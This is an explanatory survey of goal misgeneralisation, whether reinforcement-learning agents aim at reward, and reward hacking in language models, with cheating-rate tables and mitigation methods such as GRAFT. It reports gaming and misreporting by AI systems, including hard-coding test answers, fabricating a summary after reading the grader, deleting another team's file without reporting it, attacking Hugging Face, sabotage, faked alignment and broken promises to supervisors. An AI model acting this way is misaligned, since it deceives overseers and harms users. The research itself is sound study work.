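*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why a small share of unusual levels may not be enough, despite the 2% result. Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 in any level, and 1% of the training levels have the cheese away from the corner. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average compared with the best possible agent. If training stops once the agent is within 0.01 of the best average, it can therefore produce an agent that always goes to the corner. In the game itself, where the cheese could be anywhere, that agent would usually earn nothing.

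Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three small mazes to measure the effect. With ordinary training, agents learned the wrong goal in two of them until about 10% of the levels separated the two goals. In the third, 1% was enough to prevent this. So Langosco's 2% is not a general threshold.

They propose choosing training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return that the agent gets. An agent that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a large regret when it is elsewhere. A program that looks for high-regret levels will therefore find the levels with moved cheese and use them more often, until the agent goes for the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is nearly as small as possible cannot misgeneralise badly on any mixture of the available levels, provided it can see the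 whole level. (The proof covers ideal training, which current algorithms only approximate.)

In the corner maze, every version of the method worked when only 1% of levels were unusual, while ordinary training failed. The method did less well when the agent hardly ever came across an unusual level. It also needs an estimate of the best possible return, and in a maze with keys and chests, a poor estimate made one version do worse than ordinary training. The designer must also be able to generate the unusual levels and reward the agent correctly in them.

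According to Shah and colleagues, a core difficulty is that designers have to anticipate what to vary during training. In one experiment, an agent collected apples for reward while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields for protection. They trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, while an agent trained on 100-step episodes did not. The first agent's training lacked variety in episode length, which a designer might not think of as part of the level.

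Armstrong and colleagues tested an algorithm that asks a person which goal is intended. It used images from 50 levels with moved coins, without any reward information, to produce two candidate goals that both fitted the training data. A person then picked the right one from two sample images. After further training on that goal, the agent collected 71.70% of the coins, compared with 65.42% for an agent that hedged by pursuing both candidates. The method needed very little human input, but the right goal had to be among the algorithm's candidates.

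### Inferring a goal from behaviour

To say that an agent has learned the wrong goal, researchers need to say when it has a goal at all. An agent that gets stuck or wanders about in a new maze has lost its skills, and this is an ordinary failure. Langosco and colleagues separate the two by comparing two explanations of the agent's path τ:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ|R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ|d) η(d)

The first sum runs over possible reward functions R and gives the probability of the path if the agent is trying to maximise one of them, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand, η(R). The second runs over "devices", fixed rules d for reacting to what the agent currently observes. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns a low reward in the new environment and the first sum gives its paths a higher probability, on average, than the second.

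A test of the definition used simulated paths in a small grid. Paths that led straight to the goal's old location were millions of times more probable under the goal-seeking explanation than under the device explanation. For paths that mostly wandered at random, the device explanation was about 14 times more probable.

The definition works in a small grid because there are few possible goals to list. Langosco and colleagues admit that in a complex environment it is hard to choose the weights η(R) and soon infeasible to compute the sums. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that the definition does not specify how low a "low" reward has to be. Shah and colleagues define a goal more loosely, as any task that the agent's behaviour performs well. They also require that the agent could have achieved the intended goal in the new setting, since otherwise it may lack the skill.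 Several goals can fit the same behaviour, and none of them has to correspond to anything inside the network.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the internals of one of Langosco's maze agents. In training, the cheese had always been in a five-by-five region at the top right. They tested the network on about 5,000 mazes in which it had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner, and it reached the cheese in about 71% of them. The choice depended on the maze's layout, and the agent was more likely to reach the cheese when it was close by. Eleven of the 128 channels at one point in the network tracked the cheese's location. By changing one of the 32,768 numbers there, Mini and colleagues could often send the agent to a place they chose.

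This agent's network tracked the cheese and often went for it, but also tended to head for the corner, so "its goal is the corner" is a rather poor summary of its behaviour. Someone who tested it on a few mazes could have described it as having either goal.

### Whether the agent aims at reward

Getting as much reward as possible is another goal that coincides with collecting the coin in training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) accordingly says that reward tampering can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralisation. Researchers disagree about whether training tends to produce agents with this goal.

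Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reinforcement learning generally does not produce reward optimisers, meaning agents that reliably choose reward without the task over the task without reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the processes in the network that led to the action. These processes probably concern rubbish, for example "if rubbish is in view, grab it", because the robot has had no occasion to consider the button. If the robot later understands what the button does, it will judge pressing the button by the aims it already has. Pressing it would put no rubbish in the bin, and would train the robot to press buttons instead of tidying up.

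Turner argues that training selects agents for high reward and, equally, for everything that always accompanies it. If the goal is the only red object in the level, training favours reaching red objects just as strongly as reaching the goal. Evolution selected for reproductive success, yet most human desires are for other things. Proofs that an algorithm finds the policy with the highest reward do not rule out the agent learning a different goal, because they assume that the agent tries everything, and a robot in the real world would destroy itself before it had tried every action.

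An experiment by Shah and colleagues is consistent with an agent learning a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, it often had a partner that knew the order. The researchers then gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed this partner despite repeated penalties and scored far below an agent that moved at random. Its observations included its past reward, so it had the information that an agent aiming at reward would need to stop following. It may have been unable to use that information, though, so the result does not rule out reward as a goal in more capable agents.

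Turner's argument covers model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection by the writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The model-based agent on the five squares is a simple example, since it calculates which route has the highest predicted reward and takes that route. But it aims for predicted reward, which can be wrong in new situations, as the CoinRun critic's estimates were.

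### The case for agents that represent reward

The best reply to Turner starts from rewards that are slightly wrong. Mallen and Shlegeris make it in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). Training strengthens whatever motives lead to high reward. If some of the tests used to grade a programming agent contain mistakes, an agent that aims to write correct code will fail them, while an agent that aims at reward will find out what they accept. The two goals no longer coincide, and training favours the second. On the five squares with the reappearing coin and γ = 0.99, an agent that heads for the flag gets at most 10.70 and an agent that aims at reward gets 50.25. (So does an agent that merely likes coins.)

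Their second argument is based on the variety of tasks. A liking for coins doesn't help in a task without coins, but an agent that can work out what the reward depends on can use that ability in any task. When such an agent meets an unfamiliar task, training strengthens the general motive more than narrow ones such as the liking for coins. Turner had conceded a version of this point, that a broad range of tasks might reinforce thinking about reward.

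*Physics of RL* (2026) turns the second argument into a small mathematical model. Suppose an agent reasons explicitly about reward in a fraction p of its attempts. If S is its average reward when it does so and L its average reward when it doesn't, its overall average is

p S + (1 − p) L

As with the jump in the earlier example, policy-gradient training then changes the strength of this reasoning by α p (1 − p)(S − L) per attempt on average. With α = 0.1, p = 0.001, S = 0.8 and L = 0.5, this is only about 0.00003. The agent's ordinary skill may well improve first, and once L has caught up with S, training stops strengthening the reasoning. But suppose there are 100 environments, and the reasoning transfers fully between them while the ordinary skills do not transfer at all. One attempt in each environment then adds about 0.003 to the strength of the reasoning, while each ordinary skill improves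 only through attempts in its own environment. The rarer the reasoning is at the start, the more environments are needed for it to prevail over the ordinary skills.

Varied levels taught the agent to go for the coin, so similar variety on a much larger scale might teach a more capable agent to go for the reward. This conclusion depends on the assumptions that reasoning about reward helps and transfers at least as well as other skills. A reader of the model pointed out that arithmetic, which has nothing to do with seeking reward, probably transfers well too.

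In *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner withdraws the earlier argument that agents know nothing about reward early in training, because language models have read about it before reinforcement learning begins. Turner now considers reward optimisers more likely than Turner did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce them spontaneously. A model that hard-codes the expected answers to pass a test has found an unintended solution, but this does not show that it values reward for its own sake. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" may be using "reward" to mean only doing well.

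### Evidence that would separate the views

More examples of high reward in training cannot show which of these views is right. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of agent that could perform about equally well in training but may behave very differently afterward: one that seeks reward, one that earns reward to gain influence later for some long-term aim, and one with a collection of narrow motives that together happen to earn high reward.

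The most direct test is to make the agent choose between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting reward. Turner would consider himself wrong if an agent chose the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and also tried to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by changing the code that computes it. The behaviour would have to come from standard training, because developers could easily produce it by telling a model to maximise reward.

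Other experiments could test why agents become reward optimisers. If the toy model is right, agents trained on more environments should reason about reward more often, as long as the starting rate and the benefit of such reasoning stay the same. Researchers could also train a model on text that never mentions AI or rewards. If it still became a reward optimiser, it could not have picked up the idea from stories about AI.

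Mallen and Shlegeris also discuss tests in which developers credibly promise a high reward for some harmful or useless action. A reward-seeker accepts, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency away. An agent that wants to keep its influence has a reason to refuse, to avoid revealing itself. An agent that wants to do the task properly would also refuse, so the developers cannot tell from a refusal which of these two agents they have.

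## Language models trained against tests and graders

To train a language model to write code, a developer can run a set of tests on each of its answers and give a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Passing the tests corresponds to reaching the flag. The state is the problem and the text the model has written so far, each action adds another piece of text, and the episode ends when the model submits its answer.

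Researchers call training against tests reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because a program can verify the result. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares it with two other ways of grading language models: a reward model trained on people's choices, and a second AI model acting as judge. The verifier seems the most trustworthy of the three because flattery can't affect its score, but it checks only the result. Wang and colleagues point out that a valid proof and a fabricated argument may get the same score.

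### Eight attempts at one problem

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a policy-gradient method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline, so the method needs no critic. The advantage of attempt i is

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

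Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a coding task and two pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each pass gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. GRPO makes the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
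|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If no attempt passes, the model learns nothing, like the agent that never reaches the flag.

Suppose the task is to write a function that finds the largest number in a list, and the tests try three lists. One of the two passing attempts compares the numbers and keeps the largest. The other only contains the expected answers for those three lists, so it would fail on any other list. Both get a reward of 1 and an advantage of +1.73, so GRPO strengthens them equally. A genuine attempt with one typing error gets an advantage of −0.58, the same as an attempt that makes no sense.

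Training favours writing for the tests more strongly on harder problems. If seven honest attempts fail and one attempt written for the tests passes, that attempt gets +2.65 and each honest attempt gets −0.38. More generally, suppose the model writes for the tests in a small share of its attempts and always passes when it does. The average push towards this habit depends on how much more often those attempts pass than honest ones. The difference in pass rate is 0.1 on problems that honest work solves 90% of the time and 0.9 on problems that it solves 10% of the time, so the push is nine times as strong on the harder problems.

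### How often models exploit their tasks

Researchers count different things as cheating, so a reported rate of cheating is hard to interpret without the definition used. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) count an action as cheating if it scores highly but the model's developers or users did not intend it. They built eight settings where a model can do this.

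| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Sending a rating link to angry customers less often than to friendly ones |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer for a task whose description is missing |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival email assistant more often than one about a different tool |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by logging an invalid sale |
| Coding, easy problems | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong output |
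| Coding, hard problems | The same |
| Multiple choice, score revealed | Picking a wrong answer that the prompt describes as high-scoring |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Picking a misaligned action that the prompt links to high reward |

For customer service and email, the rate is the difference between two conditions. A model that left out the rating link for 50% of angry customers and 20% of friendly ones would have a rate of 30%.

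Every frontier model tested gamed its task at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. In one data-entry run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that an article it had to summarise was missing. It read the code that would grade its work, saw that the code checked only the format, and made up a summary.

The coding measure is open to dispute because the instructions ask for code that passes the tests, and some programmers would say that a model that satisfies a wrong test has done its job. But the model could withdraw without submitting anything if it noticed a mistake. Giving the model an option like this, or explicitly asking it not to exploit a particular feature of the task, lowered the rates substantially but not to zero.

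All of these models now have successors. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published rates for 20 models, including some of the newest, in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating here covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

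The table combines rates from the tracker with rates from *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
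| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a third definition in its tests of hacking skills, where a model has to find a hidden "flag" within set limits. AISI counts as cheating any shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or banned by the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules.

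A model's behavior can depend heavily on how clearly a task states its rules. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to play chess against a strong program, in a test of its "ability to play chess". The model used a chess engine in all 20 attempts and never disclosed this in its final answer. When Hoang added a definition of the model's own ability as what it can work out for itself, the model used the engine in none of five attempts. Five attempts is a small sample, but a change this large is hard to attribute to chance. At least in this case, the model's use of the engine depended on the task's loose wording.

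### What training does to the rate

Nishimura-Gasparian's team compared four pairs of models whose weights are public. In each pair, the second model was the first model after further training, which included reinforcement learning for reasoning on material such as mathematics and coding problems. The second model gamed its tasks more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. (A 170% increase would raise a rate from 10% to 27%.) The smallest increase was in a pair whose first model had already learned from the written reasoning of other reasoning models. Averaged over the models, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others.

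Ability explains part of this, because some of the earlier models had trouble making any progress in the more complicated settings, and a model that can't get through a task can't game it. The amount of reasoning at test time made less difference than the training. All six models in that comparison gamed more at a high reasoning setting than at a low one, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. The two Claude models had their highest or joint-highest rates with no reasoning.

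*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, trained models in four environments with built-in loopholes and counted how often the models used them. The models often learned to do so without being told. The shortcuts were acting safely only in test-like situations, overclaiming that an answer was correct, copying text to raise an automatic score, and changing an exposed score field. In some cases, the ordinary measure of performance stayed level or improved while the shortcut became more common, so a developer who watched only that measure would have missed the problem.

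Some of these habits carried over to other environments, but only to a limited extent. Other models also learned them from training on the first model's outputs. In several cases, a habit was harder to remove from a model that had learned it through reinforcement learning than from one that had copied it.

### What else changes in a model that learns to cheat

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave a pretrained model hints about how to exploit rewards and then trained it on some of the company's real coding environments. The model learned to exploit the environments, as the researchers had intended. It also began doing things the environments had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious actors, reasoning about malicious goals, pretending to share its developers' aims, and trying to sabotage code, including the code for the study.

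Training the model further on people's preferences in ordinary chats only partly helped. The model then seemed aligned in conversation but stayed misaligned in programming work, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, by the blogger thezvi, lists three measures that worked: preventing the reward hacking, making the safety training more varied, and "inoculation prompting".

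Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that exploiting the reward is allowed. The model still learns to exploit it but doesn't develop wider misbehaviour. Prompts that strictly forbade exploiting the reward made sabotage and lying more likely. A plausible explanation is that a model that exploits the reward despite an explicit ban also learns to break rules.

This was a deliberate experiment with hints, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training has such effects. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI*, reported that Anthropic went further in 2026 and trained a reward-seeking model on purpose to see how badly it would behave. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, cite Anthropic's work as a reason to think reward hacking could lead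 to autonomous cyberattacks.

### Storing the bad habit where developers can delete it

A developer can have an automatic monitor read each attempt and subtract reward when it detects a hack. But every monitor misses some hacks, and the penalty then favours those over the ones it catches. In an October 2026 post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Hu and colleagues propose GRAFT, a method that uses the monitor without letting it affect the reward. Most of the team are in the MATS research programme, and one is at Anthropic.

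*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adds two sets of new parameters to the model before training, called "retain" and "forget". The model makes its attempts with both sets switched on, and a monitor checks them for unintended behavior. Flagged attempts update only the forget set, while the rest update both. During training, the model also practises with the retain set alone on similar tasks that have no loopholes, so that it can work without the forget set. After training, the developers delete the forget set, which removes much of what the model learned from flagged attempts.

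The experiment used Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, and an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model returns a solution and a test, and it gets the full reward if the solution passes the test. It can therefore hack the reward by replacing the test with one that always passes. Of three kinds of hack, the monitor could recognise only this one. At the start, the model hacked in 4.7% of attempts.

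| Training | Share of attempts with a hack |
|---|---|
| No countermeasure | More than half |
| Penalty for flagged attempts | About 26% |
| Both new sets, but every attempt updates both | About 22% |
| GRAFT, before deleting the forget set | Up to 38% |
| GRAFT, after deleting it | Nearly 0 |

The final GRAFT model also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the starting model when the puzzles could not be hacked. Inoculation prompting did worse in this test but matched GRAFT when only half of the puzzles could be hacked. The experiments used small models and simple monitors, and a developer would need practice tasks without loopholes, which may be hard to obtain. Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misbehaviour, and that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

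### A model with beliefs about its grader

Unlike the agent that steered the CoastRunners boat, which had no concept of being scored, a language model has been trained on text about unit tests, exams and reward functions, so it can predict what its grader will reward before it has received any reward on a task.

Reward-seeking means choosing behaviour according to what one believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, describes an example. A user asked a partly trained model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4.

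Reward-seeking and reward hacking can each occur without the other, though they are easy to confuse. Meinke (2026), who worked on the project at Apollo, goes through the four combinations in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*.

| | Does what the designer intended | Exploits the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Does not reason about reward | Solves a coding task without thinking about its score | The boat circles for points |
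| Reasons about reward | Considers writing in the expected answers, decides that a grader would notice, and solves the task properly | Decides that writing in the expected answers will score higher, and does so |

A language model can also hack out of habit, for example by always marking difficult tests as ones to skip. Whether a model acts from habit or with a grader in mind matters most when circumstances change. A model with this habit will skip difficult tests wherever it finds them, while one that behaves well because it expects a grader to notice may stop when it thinks no grader is there.

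Meinke thinks the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows this difference. OpenAI's agents attacked the platform during a test of their hacking skills. Training had surely never rewarded them for attacking Hugging Face, so he concludes that they were pursuing a high score, not repeating something that had worked before. But an agent with a general habit of getting past obstacles might have done the same without thinking about a grader, so this incident alone can't show which explanation is right.

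### Two copies with opposite beliefs

High reward alone is not enough to tell whether a model is reward-seeking. Reading the model's written reasoning helps only sometimes, because a model can act on a belief without writing it down. Testing the model by putting a claim about the grader in the prompt is also unreliable, because the model may treat the claim as a trick.

Højmark's team therefore change the model's beliefs by training it further on documents they have written, such as academic papers, news articles and textbook passages, in which some claim about the grader is true. Suppose the documents say that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, to longer for-loops. If the model then writes more comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader. But it may also have concluded that users like comprehensions, or it may be writing more of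 them only because the documents mentioned them.

To rule out these explanations, they set the grader against another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership. They train two copies of the same model. One copy learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership prefers for-loops, and the other copy learns the reverse. Both copies then do the same coding tasks, and

grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate of comprehensions in the second copy

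Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%. The gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. If the rates were reversed, the gap would be −50, and the model would be following the leadership. A model that uses comprehensions for reasons unrelated to either authority might use them in 90% of answers in both copies, for a gap of 0. Reading a lot about comprehensions doesn't affect the gap, because both copies read about them equally.

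The team applied this to several stages of a capabilities-focused training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. The run included no safety training. The grader gap rose from the early stages to the late ones, while the gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed small and comparatively flat. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not to authorities in general.

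The same method works for honesty. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds it can't complete the task without that tool. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
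|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later model was more honest than the earlier one when it expected honesty to be rewarded. Someone who tested only this condition would have concluded that training had made the model more honest in general.

### How far to trust the gap

Nobody knows the true motives of a real model, so the researchers checked the method on models whose leanings they had set. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to flatter the user, one to flatter the grader and one to flatter OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, the gap favoured the authority that the version was trained to flatter every time.

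They also tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to exploit rewards. The average grader gap was 86 points in the model based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original. The gap changed much less in the model based on Kimi K2.5, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had taken to hacking less strongly. These checks support the method, though a model that hacked purely out of habit should show no increase in the gap.

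The rise in o3 may have another explanation. If later stages of training made the model learn faster from documents about graders than from documents about users or developers, the grader gap would widen even if the model's willingness to please had stayed the same. The comparisons between other authorities don't rule this out, because none of them includes a grader.

The definition also leaves open whether the model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or for some later aim. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who studied o3's reasoning writes that people often assumed o3 just wanted reward on the current task, and so found it less worrying, but that "we can't tell what it is". The results provide only part of the evidence Turner asked for in the debate on whether agents aim at reward, since the models did what they thought the grader liked but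 did not try to change the reward signal.

The o3 stages came from a single run, before any safety training, so the results are not measurements of the model that OpenAI released. In a discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a co-author said the team had hardly explored whether the method works for other tendencies, such as flattery. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list by the same team, begins with the question of whether a reward-seeking model is harder to align at all. Meinke's statement that models now become reward-seeking "pretty convergently" therefore goes beyond what these experiments can support, although Højmark and colleagues cite other signs. For example, Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of the training episodes that Anthropic sampled.

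### Evidence that training can help

More reinforcement learning does not necessarily lead to more cheating. Two of OpenAI's newest models cheat in about 1% of Gray Swan's runs, and Gemini 4 Neon cheats much less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, although the Flash models are also smaller and cheaper. AISI's figures for the three GPT-5 models show no clear trend. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI concluded that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, including its alignment training, and not only on how capable it is.

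Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) ran a more direct experiment in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They wrote realistic conversations that test traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare, and added a small amount of this material to ordinary reinforcement learning. They compared the resulting model with one trained from the same starting point, with the same amount of computing power, but without the conversations. The model trained with the conversations did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of reward hacking and deception that were not part of its training.

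Even when the conversations about good behaviour were all about health, the model also hacked and deceived less in other fields. It was harder to push into bad behaviour with hostile prompts. After further training on bad medical advice, its behaviour outside medicine held up far better than that of a model without any reinforcement learning. However, Jagadeesh and colleagues say they can't yet tell how much of this protection comes from the beneficial traits and how much from reinforcement learning in general.

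This is the reverse of Anthropic's 2025 result, in which one bad habit spread to many kinds of behaviour. But the improvements are themselves test scores, and a model that had learned that graders reward honesty would do well on most of the same benchmarks, as the late o3 model did when it expected honesty to be rewarded. The effects lasted under hostile prompts and harmful training, which is some evidence of a deeper change. A stronger test would be to train copies of this model on documents in which its grader rewards finishing tasks over keeping promises, and see whether the copies still keep their promises.
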